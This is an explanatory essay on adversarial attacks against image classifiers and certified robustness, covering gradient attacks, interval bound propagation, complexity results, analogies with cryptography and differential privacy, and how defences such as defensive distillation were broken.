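# Attack research and provably robust models: whether attacks must be understood first, and the risk of publishing them

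## What an attack shows and what a proof shows

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model fail by giving it an input built for that purpose. In the standard case, from image recognition, an attacker takes a photograph that a model labels correctly and changes its pixels by amounts too small to see. The model then gives the altered photograph a wrong label, often with high confidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a famous early demonstration that changed the label the network GoogLeNet gave to a picture of a panda, without changing any pixel by more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

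The evidence for some defences against such attacks is that people have attacked the model and failed. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed. Researchers often argue that they have to understand attacks before they can build provably robust models, and a common worry is that publishing those attacks also helps people who want to do harm. To judge either claim, one needs to know what a successful attack shows, what a failed one shows, and what a proof adds.

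### Margins, threat models and perturbation sets

A classifier takes an input x, such as the list of an image's pixel values, and computes a score for each possible class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The margin measures by how much the right answer wins:

margin(x) = (score of the correct class) − (highest score of any other class)

A positive margin means a correct answer and a negative one a wrong answer. At zero there is a tie.

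Nobody can say whether a model withstands attack without saying which attack. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and is able to change. An attacker with white-box knowledge has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute with them. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read off the answers. The attacker may want one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or be content with any (an untargeted one). As for what the attacker can change, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, express it as a set of admissible inputs together with a limit on the distance from the original. These two conditions fix the perturbation set S(x), the exact set of changed inputs that the threat model allows. The most studied one contains every x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate:

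S(x) = all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The literature calls this the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. For images, ε = 8/255 lets each pixel's brightness change by up to 8 of 255 steps. If ε is large enough, the change can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a different answer is then reasonable, and that a test with a very small ε shows little about real robustness.

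An adversarial example is a member of S(x) that the model gets wrong although it gets x right. The model is robust at x when there is none:

for every x′ in S(x), margin(x′) > 0

Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, express the same condition as a minimisation problem. The model is robust at x exactly when the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set is above zero.

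A very small network will serve to try out everything that follows. Its input is a single number x. It has two classes, A and B, and its only moving part is the ReLU, the function that returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The score of A is always 1, and the score of B is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Let x = 0, where A is the right answer, and let the attacker change x by up to ε in either direction. The margin is

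m(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

At least one of the two ReLUs is always zero, so m(x) = 1 − |x|, which peaks at x = 0. The smallest margin in the perturbation set is 1 − ε, at the two ends, so the network is robust as long as ε is below 1. Because the exact answer is known here, it is easy to see that standard methods miss it.

### One success against any number of failures

The robustness property is a claim about every member of a set, so one adversarial example refutes it. Anyone can check the example by running the model on x′, without having to trust whoever found it. Failed attacks, however many, show only that none of the points they tested was an adversarial example.

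Trying every point is infeasible even for a small image. The handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset are grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. If each pixel can only stay as it is or move one brightness level up or down, there are already 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10³⁷⁴.

In practice, even a strong attack can miss an adversarial example that exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a small network looked robust on an MNIST image of an eight. A strong attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts failed to change the label at ε = 0.1, but an exhaustive search at the same ε found a version of the image that the network classified as a two.

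An empirical defence is one supported only by the failure of the attacks tried against it. That support is stronger when the attacks were adaptive, meaning that they were designed against the defence by someone who knew how it works. Adaptive attacks have broken a number of empirical defences. A certificate is a proof that no input in the perturbation set changes the model's answer. It covers one input and one perturbation set, and it does not establish that the answer is right. A model that labels a cat as a dog can have a valid certificate for "dog". This is not a problem on a test set, where the testers know the labels and count only the correct answers. A certified defence is a model or procedure built so that people can produce certificates for it.

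A verifier is the program that looks for the proof. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true one. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a verifier that always outputs "not proved" is sound and one that always outputs "proved" is complete. Meng and colleagues explain that soundness rules out missed violations and completeness rules out false alarms. When designers have to give one up, they usually keep soundness, because a certificate from an unsound verifier may guarantee nothing. Even so, real verifiers do contain errors. Some verifiers are sound only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%, which comes from their own random sampling and not from the input.

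### How attacks search

An attacker with white-box knowledge turns the hunt for an adversarial example into an optimisation problem. The loss L(θ, x, y) is the number that training tries to make small; it is high when a model with parameters θ gives the correct label y a poor score. The attacker tries to make it large. Goodfellow and colleagues do so in one step, with what they call the fast gradient sign method:

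x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising each coordinate of the input would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps that direction and discards the gradient's size. The attack then moves each coordinate by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

A linear model is the easiest case for seeing why such a crude step works. It scores an input by multiplying each coordinate by a weight and adding the results. If every coordinate moves by ε in the harmful direction, the score changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is ε · w · n for n coordinates with an average absolute weight of w. The change to the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. They also tried the attack on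 logistic regression, a linear model, trained to tell threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% on the attacked ones at ε = 0.25.

For a linear model, a single gradient step produces the most damaging perturbation allowed. If it fails, no other allowed perturbation can succeed, so the failed attack proves the model robust on that input. A failed attack is a proof only when a separate argument shows that the attack would have found any adversarial example that existed. Nobody has such an argument for gradient attacks on deep networks.

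The loss of a deep network bends, so several small steps usually do better than one large one. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step and stays inside the perturbation set:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any point outside S(x) to the nearest point inside. For the ℓ∞ ball, this is just clipping each coordinate to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. In the simplest version, the search starts at the original input. PGD often needs only a few steps. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of three steps to fool an undefended image network at ε = 4/255. Against a defended model, some images are still classified correctly after thousands of steps, and there is no way to know beforehand which of them will eventually be misclassified.

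With the tent-shaped margin and ε = 1.2, adversarial examples exist, since m(1.2) = −0.2, but PGD can't find them if it starts at x = 0. Suppose the loss is −m, so that raising the loss lowers the margin. The ReLU has no derivative at zero, and software by convention uses zero there. (Any other fixed value would also give a zero gradient, because the contributions of the two ReLUs cancel.) The gradient and its sign are therefore zero, so PGD stays at x = 0, with a margin of 1, however many steps it takes. The one-step attack fails in the same way.

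A second run on the same network starts instead at a random point, say x = 0.3, and takes steps of 0.25. The gradient now points away from zero, so the search moves to 0.55, 0.8 and then 1.05, where the margin is −0.05. The search has found an adversarial example in three steps.

On large networks, attacks can get stuck in less obvious ways. Doldo and colleagues observed PGD jumping back and forth between the same points on the boundary of the perturbation set. Since each step depends only on the current point, a search that returns to an old point will keep repeating itself, and they use this to stop hopeless runs early without changing their outcome. The usual remedy is to restart from random points, but this has limits. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several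 images and found that it kept ending at nearly the same loss. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) computed the smallest change that would fool a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and compared it with the best change a related attack had found. The attack came close on average, but in many instances the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller, and adding random steps to the attack did not help much.

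### How a proof covers every point

A verifier cannot visit every point either, but it can compute with whole ranges of values at once. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest method of this kind, passes lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. At each layer, the limits enclose every value that any allowed input could produce.

Most layers first multiply by a matrix of weights W and add a constant vector b. Write the incoming ranges as centres μ and half-widths r. The outgoing ones are

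μ′ = Wμ + b  and  r′ = |W|r

where |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. The centre moves as an ordinary input would. The half-widths add up without regard to sign, because the worst case may lie on either side. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so one simply applies it to both limits. If the lower limit on the margin comes out above zero at the end, every input in the perturbation set has a positive margin, and that is a certificate. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

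In the example, x runs from −ε to ε, and so does −x. After the ReLUs both values lie between 0 and ε. The last layer subtracts both from 1, which gives a centre of 1 − ε and a half-width of ε, so IBP puts the margin between 1 − 2ε and 1.

The true minimum is 1 − ε. The interval bound is ε lower because it treats the two ReLUs as independent. ReLU(x) reaches ε only at the right end of x's range, and ReLU(−x) reaches ε only at the left end. No input does both, but the interval calculation doesn't account for this.

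At ε = 0.4, IBP's lower limit is loose but still above zero, at 0.2, so it proves the network robust. At ε = 0.6, the limit falls to −0.2 and IBP proves nothing, although the network is still robust, with a true minimum of 0.4. A negative lower limit is not a counterexample, so the question stays open, as it does when an attack fails to find one.

We can get around this by splitting the problem into two cases. When x ≥ 0, −x is never positive, so the second ReLU is zero, the first lies between 0 and 0.6, and IBP gives a margin of at least 0.4. By symmetry, the same bound holds when x ≤ 0. The two cases cover the whole perturbation set, so the margin is at least 0.4 everywhere.

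Complete verifiers for ReLU networks use the same approach. Once every ReLU is fixed on one side of its corner, the network is linear on that piece, and standard methods solve linear problems exactly. But a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a sound and complete verifier that delays splitting into cases for as long as it can. They proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, where splitting on every ReLU could have produced about 10⁹⁰ cases.

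They also argued that the worst case cannot go away, because the problem is NP-complete. That is, a proposed adversarial example is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the proof and showed that the hardness remains with a single hidden layer and a single output, which is the shape of the example above. (Strictly, NP-complete describes the search for a violating input. Proving that there is none is the mirror problem, coNP-complete.)

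Adding many tents together shows where the hardness comes from. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, notes that ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), the pair of ReLUs from m(x) with a difference as input, equals |xᵢ − xⱼ|. If we add one such term for each link in a network of points and let each xᵢ range from 0 to 1, the largest possible sum is the greatest number of links we can cut by dividing the points into two groups. Finding that number is a classic NP-hard problem. Soltanalian's main result is that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, small random noise on the weights does not make exact verification easy in general. The result concerns networks chosen to be hard, and does not establish how hard typical trained networks are to verify.

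Accepting an approximate answer does not fully remove the difficulty. According to Li and colleagues, unless P = NP, no fast verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact verifier would.

### Three accuracies and their order

Researchers report a model's results on a whole test set as percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly when nobody interferes. Three other percentages describe how the model behaves under a threat model.

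- Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier has produced a certificate.
- True robust accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and at which it is in fact robust.
- Accuracy under attack is the share that the model classifies correctly both before and after a particular attack.

They always stand in the same order:

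certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The first inequality holds because a sound verifier issues certificates only where the model is robust, so every input that counts towards certified accuracy also counts towards true robust accuracy. The second holds because an attack cannot find an adversarial example where the perturbation set contains none, so every input at which the model is robust survives the attack. The argument requires a sound verifier and the same test inputs and perturbation set throughout. A weak attack still gives a valid upper limit, but one too high to be useful.

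The gap between verified and true robust accuracy can reach 100 percentage points, and so can the gap between true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack. Suppose the small network's test set contains only x = 0. At ε = 0.6, verified accuracy with plain IBP is 0%, although true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack are both 100%. At ε = 1.2, verified and true robust accuracy are both 0%, but accuracy under a PGD attack started from x = 0 is still 100%.

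Usually only the lower and upper limits on robust accuracy can be computed. Papers often report accuracy under attack as "robust accuracy", so readers may mistake an upper limit for the true figure. In practice, even a complete verifier tends to give only a lower limit, because it runs out of time. Gowal and colleagues gave theirs ten minutes per image, then tried a looser method, and counted every image that remained undecided as attackable. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, this gave a certified accuracy of 97.77%, and the true figure may be higher. More computation can also tighten the upper limit, but the amount needed can be large. Doldo and colleagues estimate that a 1,000-step PGD evaluation on the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, takes as many passes through the network as 100 rounds of training on the full dataset.

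### Training against the worst case

Attacks also have a use in building models. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small on the training data. In adversarial training the attacker moves first. Mądry and colleagues write it as

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed change that most increases the model's loss, and in the outer minimization, the trainer chooses parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. If someone could solve the inner problem exactly and bring the resulting loss close to zero on every training example, the model would be robust to any allowed attack on those examples.

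In practice, trainers use PGD to approximate the inner maximum. They run the attack on each batch of examples, update the parameters on the attacked versions, and repeat. Mądry and colleagues trained networks that, under the strongest attacks they tried, kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The loss at the point PGD returns can equal the true maximum over the perturbation set but never exceed it, so training may minimize an underestimate of the worst-case loss. This underestimate can be large, as in the tent example with ε = 1.2, where PGD that always started at x = 0 would find a margin of 1 and leave the trainer little to correct. IBP's limits on the scores instead give a loss at least as high as the true maximum. Gowal and colleagues include that loss in their training objective, as do several other methods that yield certificates.

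## The argument that attacks must be studied first

Adversarial training cannot run without an attack, while training on IBP's limits never calls one. So when someone argues that attacks must come before provably robust models, a good deal depends on what "must" means and on which part of the work they have in mind. The argument contains at least four claims, and some hold up much better than others:

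- Demand: attacks show that untested or weakly tested defences fail, so people need proofs.
- Scope: a proof covers a stated perturbation set, and only knowledge of attacks tells people which set matters.
- Construction: methods for building certified models use attacks as a component.
- Checking: attacks expose errors in supposed proofs.

The strongest version of each claim is that attacks are logically necessary, so no proof would be possible without them. A weaker version is that attacks came first historically and prompted the proofs. Another weaker version is that attack research is useful in practice because it makes proofs easier to get or more relevant. These versions are easy to confuse because most of the evidence is historical and "must" suggests necessity. Even if attacks did come first, proofs might have been possible without them.

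### Why a prover need not know any attacks

A certificate covers every input in its perturbation set, including those that only a future attack would try. Someone could produce a certificate without knowing about adversarial attacks.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, build this into their notation. They let A stand for any attacker, meaning any rule that turns the input x into a member A(x) of the perturbation set, and A_opt for the best possible attacker. With two classes, let f be the wrong class's lead over the right one, which is the margin with its sign reversed. Then

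f(A(x)) ≤ f(A_opt(x)) ≤ U(x)

where U(x) is an upper limit that a computer can work out from the input and the network's weights. If U(x) is below zero, every attacker fails. Nobody ever has to replace A with an actual attack. The proof by cases for the small network did not need one either.

Some early papers on certified defences went further and presented proof as a way out of the cycle of attack and defence. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, describe an arms race in which people harden classifiers against existing attacks and others then develop a new class of attack that succeeds. They argue that the attackers effectively win, since being fooled even once may have serious consequences. They propose a classifier with a guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows everything about it. Raghunathan and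 colleagues ask in the abstract of one paper, "Can we somehow end this arms race?" Their second paper, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), again presents certified defences as a promising way to end it.

Raghunathan and colleagues also object to training on attacks because it minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. This will favour parameters for which the bound is far too low, where the attack fails but the model isn't robust. Minimising an upper bound tends to avoid parameters for which the bound is loose, because there it makes the model look worse than it is.

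Both groups proved limits on test error that do not depend on which attacks had been tried. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer and proved that no attack could raise its test error above 35%. Wong and Kolter lowered that limit to 5.8% with a deeper, convolutional network.

### What the objection leaves standing

The objection is logically correct, but somebody has to choose the set of attacks that a certificate covers. Raghunathan and colleagues took theirs from the paper that introduced adversarial examples for deep networks, and they call it a proxy for changes too small to see. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, call such neighbourhoods "somewhat arbitrary and conservative". They write that the region in which the right answer stays the same is presumably larger and less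 regular in shape. Wong and Kolter themselves mention attacks on real-world objects, which need not respect any limit on how far each pixel changes. A certificate for small pixel changes remains true when someone puts a sticker on a road sign, but it doesn't protect against the sticker.

This reply also has a limit, because the prover needs a threat model, which is not the same as an attack. Dreossi and colleagues treat robustness as an ordinary problem in formal verification, with a system, an environment (here, the adversary) and a specification the system should meet. An engineer can describe an environment without having seen a successful attack, for example from the known error of a camera. Katz and colleagues based the properties they proved about aircraft networks on what a collision-avoidance system ought to do. So the scope claim is false if it means that only attacks can supply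 a perturbation set. It is much more plausible as practical advice, since real attackers look for whatever the set left out, and people who have never studied attacks are likely to leave out a lot.

The demand claim is not logically necessary either. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that finding n inputs on which a model fails shows that there are at least n, whereas a security guarantee requires knowing that there are at most n. That is a good argument for proofs even if nobody has ever broken a defence. Historically, though, the claim is well supported, and some of the best evidence comes from the papers that proposed proofs as a solution. Wong and Kolter and Raghunathan and colleagues both open with defences that later attacks defeated. DeepMind (2019) likewise reported that many models that looked robust against weak attacks had an accuracy of essentially 0% against stronger ones. Interest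 in proofs did not depend wholly on such failures, since Goodfellow and Papernot trace the first verifier of this kind to 2010, three years before the paper on deep networks.

Attacks are also useful when a verifier fails to find a proof, because a successful attack shows that the network itself needs improving. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) says adversarial examples are worth studying because they provide a lower bound on a system's error where formal verification is impossible. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) writes that "you can't fix something if you don't know it's broken". Knowing that it is broken may not be enough to fix it, however. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini reports that over nine thousand papers in ten years have brought very limited progress on making image classifiers robust.

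For the construction claim, it helps to look at where a certificate's mathematics came from. The fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack, treats the network as if it were linear. It estimates the worst value of f in the perturbation set as

f(x) + ε‖∇f(x)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The estimate is good only if the gradient hardly changes within the set. Several defences that trained against it made f bend sharply near the training points. The attack then failed, but the adversarial examples were still there. Researchers call this gradient masking. Carlini, in *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, lists it among the lessons of broken defences and argues that the field should measure progress by how much it learns.

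Raghunathan and colleagues put this lesson to use. They replace the gradient at x with the largest gradient anywhere in the set:

f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε · max over z in S(x) of ‖∇f(z)‖₁

Unlike the attack's estimate, this inequality always holds. In the small network at x = 0, the gradient is zero, so the one-step estimate of the lowest margin is 1 for every ε. The steepest slope anywhere is 1, so the margin can fall by at most ε, and the new bound gives 1 − ε, which is exact. Nobody can compute the maximum slope quickly for larger networks, so Raghunathan and colleagues bound it from above with a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. Their training never runs an attack, but they arrived at the bound by asking why one particular attack was misleading, which supports the practical form of the construction claim.

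Attacks can check a proof by finding an adversarial example where the proof rules one out. Goodfellow and Papernot describe a verifier that handled networks as large as ImageNet classifiers by assuming, among other things, that only some of the hidden units matter for each input. An attacker who manipulated a unit that the verifier had ignored could produce an adversarial example in a neighbourhood that the verifier had passed, which would prove the verifier wrong. But there are other ways to find such errors, and Goodfellow and Papernot found this one by reading the verifier's assumptions. Since nobody can check a proof before it exists, the use of attacks to check proofs is a reason to study them, but not to study them first.

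### A search inside a search

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, give what looks like a mathematical version of the argument. For a ReLU classifier with parameters θ and an input x, they compare the difficulty of these questions:

- Attacking: is there an x′ in S(x) that changes the answer?
- Certifying: does every x′ in S(x) leave the answer unchanged?
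- Building: is there a θ for which every x′ in S(x) leaves the answer unchanged?

Attacking a model is NP-complete and certifying one is coNP-complete, as in the earlier results on verification. Building a robust model requires a search for parameters that contains the attacker's search within it. Marro and Lombardi prove that this problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᴾ, even when the model has to be robust at only one input. Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems that an NP search could solve with an oracle that instantly answers any NP question. Most complexity theorists believe, without proof, that Σ₂ᴾ is strictly harder than NP. If they are right, building a robust model would still be hard even with a perfect, instantaneous attack.

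The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network can compute any logical formula. Suppose some of the formula's variables are the network's parameters and the rest are its inputs. Finding robust parameters then means setting the parameter variables so that the formula gives the same result however an opponent sets the inputs. This is a standard hard problem in Σ₂ᴾ.

Marro and Lombardi offer the result as an explanation of why attackers have so often beaten defenders, and it does show that the attacker's problem is part of the defender's. But "attack" here means a search problem, not the techniques that people discover and publish, so the theorem doesn't imply that anybody has to study PGD. The theorem is also about the worst case, and its proof uses networks designed to encode formulas, regardless of how likely such networks are to arise in practice. A trainer also doesn't have to answer the building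 question in general. It is enough to find some parameters that pass a test of robustness that takes little compute, such as IBP. IBP will reject some robust networks, but it avoids the inner search.

The same paper gives an example of a certified defence that does include an attack. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack runs an attack on every input and flags the input if the attack succeeds. Suppose someone has changed x into an adversarial example x′ at a distance of at most ε. Then x also lies within ε of x′ and gets a different answer, so an attack on x′ can find x, and the system flags x′. If the attack is exact, meaning that it finds a solution whenever there is one, the system flags every adversarial example within ε. This reverses the asymmetry, because running the defence is NP-hard, while fooling it with changes larger than ε is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. However, an exact attack is itself a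 complete verifier, so the construction claim is true almost by definition here, and the example gives little reason to study ordinary attacks.

Ordinary attacks may still come close to finding the nearest adversarial example. Marro and Lombardi took about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared an exact solver with a pool of six attacks plus random noise. On average, the pool overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by 2% to 5%, depending on the dataset and settings, and the error was regular enough to be largely corrected for. This is encouraging, but the networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, the comparison left out the 12% to 16% of cases in which the solver did not find the exact answer, and the result gives no guarantee for any single input.

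### Broken ciphers and the definition of security

Supporters of the argument can point to cryptography, where people broke ciphers for about two thousand years before anyone defined what breaking one means. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali wrote that definition as graduate students in the early 1980s. *Proofs Probable*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that they counted an encryption method as secure if an adversary who knows two messages and sees both encrypted can do no better than guess which is which. The definition does not mention any technique for breaking ciphers. They then designed methods for which learning anything about a message is at least as hard as solving a problem that mathematicians believe is intractable, such as factoring large numbers.

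Attacks on ciphers came centuries before a definition of secure encryption, but that is also a problem for the argument. If broken ciphers were enough to produce a definition, it should have arrived much sooner. The cryptographer Mihir Bellare told the magazine he found it amazing that nobody in all that time had seriously asked the question. According to MIT News, Goldwasser and Micali's work grew out of the puzzle of how to play a fair game of poker over the telephone. An attack played a part, since Richard Lipton had shown that an earlier scheme for telephone poker leaked partial information about the cards. Goldwasser and Micali's definition requires encryption to hide such information. This one well-chosen attack may therefore have helped more than centuries of others, by showing what the definition had to cover.

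A closer parallel to certified defences comes from the 1990s. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had introduced differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and looks for output differences that turn up too often. Nyberg and Knudsen responded in *Provable Security Against a Differential Attack* with a cipher they proved resistant. After four or five rounds of scrambling, no output difference has a probability above 2⁻⁶¹, and they suggested using at least six rounds. A few years later, Jakobsen and Knudsen broke the six-round version in *The Interpolation Attack on Block Ciphers*, with 512 chosen messages and work equal to about 2⁴¹ encryptions. Their attack relied on each round's output bits being only quadratic functions of its input bits, a property the original proof had also used.

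The proof was correct, but it covered differential attacks, and this was another kind of attack. Knowledge of an attack was logically necessary here, since nobody can state a theorem about differential cryptanalysis without knowing what it is. Robustness certificates are different because they cover a set of inputs, regardless of how an attacker searches it. To get past one, an attacker has to use an input from outside the set.

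In August 2019, Carlini, in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (2019), asked whether machine-learning security was where cryptography had been in the 1990s. His answer was that it was further back: "We are crypto pre-Shannon". (Claude Shannon gave secrecy a mathematical theory in the 1940s.) One of Carlini's reasons was a comparison of how often attacks succeed, which he credited to the computer scientist David Evans:

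| Field | Normal success rate of attacks | Rate at which a defence counts as broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| Computer systems | 2⁻³² | 2⁻²⁰ |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹ | 2⁰ |

A cipher has a serious problem if an attacker's tiny chance of success doubles, while a machine-learning defence is considered acceptable if attacks succeed only half the time. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because one is the chance of guessing a key and the other is the share of images that an attack can change, but they illustrate how low the standard for machine-learning defences was. Evans (2019), in *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, repeated the verdict twelve days later and asked whether machine learning could ever have threat models as precise as those of cryptography.

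Pre-Shannon cryptography had plenty of attacks and no theory of security, so the comparison supports better definitions at least as much as it supports more attacks. Carlini later viewed the proofs more favourably. In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, he complained that researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break, but the result that surprised him most was certified robustness on ImageNet.

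### Reconstructed databases and differential privacy

Privacy research moved from an attack to a definition of privacy in three years. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim considered a database that holds one secret bit for each of n people. It reports how many people in a given group have a 1, with some error added to each answer to protect them. They proved that if the errors are much smaller than √n, an attacker who asks about enough random groups can efficiently reconstruct almost the whole database. The attacker finds a list of n values that fits all the answers to within the allowed error, then rounds each value to 0 or 1. A list that was wrong about many people would give a clearly wrong count for at least one group, so any list that fits must be nearly right.

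In 2006, Nissim, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith published the definition now known as differential privacy. It applies to a randomised procedure M that takes a database and returns a result. For any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set R of possible results, it requires

Pr[M(D) is in R] ≤ c · Pr[M(D′) is in R]

where c is a constant, ideally only a little above 1. Whatever comes out is then almost as likely without your data as with it. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017), hold this up as an inspiration for defences against adversarial examples. The guarantee assumes nothing about what the adversary knows or can do, so it also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

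Reconstruction does not appear in the definition, and somebody could have written the definition without Dinur and Nissim's result. Their result ruled out the easy alternative of adding a little noise and assuming it was enough. This is the most convincing case for the demand claim, because their attack works on every system that answers too many such questions too accurately, whereas most attacks on machine-learning defences break one design and leave open whether the next one will hold.

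Differential privacy was also easier to define precisely than robustness for image classifiers. Its definition compares databases that differ in one person's record, and what counts as one person's record is usually clear. The equivalent for images would be a change that leaves the right answer the same, but nobody has exactly described all such changes.

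## Broken defences and the demand for proof

Image classifiers have no counterpart to Dinur and Nissim's attack, so for them the claim that attacks create demand for proof rests on a long series of separate failed defences. Carlini and colleagues say they turned to formal verification because new attacks had quickly defeated most defences. Whether that reasoning is sound depends on why the defences failed.

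### Defensive distillation

The last step of a classifier is usually the softmax, which turns the scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. In defensive distillation, the trainer first trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100. A second network of the same shape then learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities at that temperature, and T is set back to 1 when the second network is used. Its designers hoped that training on graded probabilities instead of hard labels would leave the second network with fewer blind spots. In early tests, the defence cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

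In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method. The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that a slightly modified standard attack made distilled networks give a chosen wrong label to 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented stronger attacks that succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image tried and fooled distilled networks almost as easily as ordinary ones.

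They also worked out why the older attacks had failed. Training divides the scores by T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. In one experiment, the absolute values of the scores added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. When T is set back to 1, the softmax gives the wrong classes probabilities so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The gradient of the standard loss is computed from these probabilities, so it also rounds to zero, and an attack that follows it leaves the input unchanged.

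We can do the same to the small network with margin 1 − |x| by multiplying both of its scores by 1,000. This changes none of its answers, so the adversarial examples at ε = 1.2 stay the same. But at x = 0.3, the right class now leads by 700 instead of 0.7, and the softmax gives the wrong class a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁴, which the computer stores as zero. PGD on the standard loss therefore stays at 0.3, although it earlier succeeded from there in three steps. PGD on the margin itself still succeeds, because the margin's slope is still nonzero.

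Carlini and Wagner likewise built their loss from the raw scores. Dividing the scores by T before the softmax repaired one of the older attacks but not the fast gradient sign method, and they could not explain why.

### The defences at ICLR 2018

Defences published after distillation also failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined all nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly, while staying within the threat model stated in each defence's paper. They also identified three ways a defence can hide its gradients.

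Some defences include a step with no useful derivative. One of them replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so a gradient method can't work out which changes would help the attack. Athalye and colleagues got round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real step when computing the network's answer and a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. Combined with adversarial training, this defence had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. The new attack reduced that to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone.

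Other defences use randomness. One resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so that a gradient computed for one random choice was of little use against the next. The paper proposing this defence described an attack over a larger range of these choices as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged the gradient over many random draws reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

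The third way is to pass the image through a very long computation that makes gradients vanish or explode. PixelDefend, for example, moved each image step by step towards a more probable one nearby before classifying it. It reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but an attack using BPDA reduced this to 9%.

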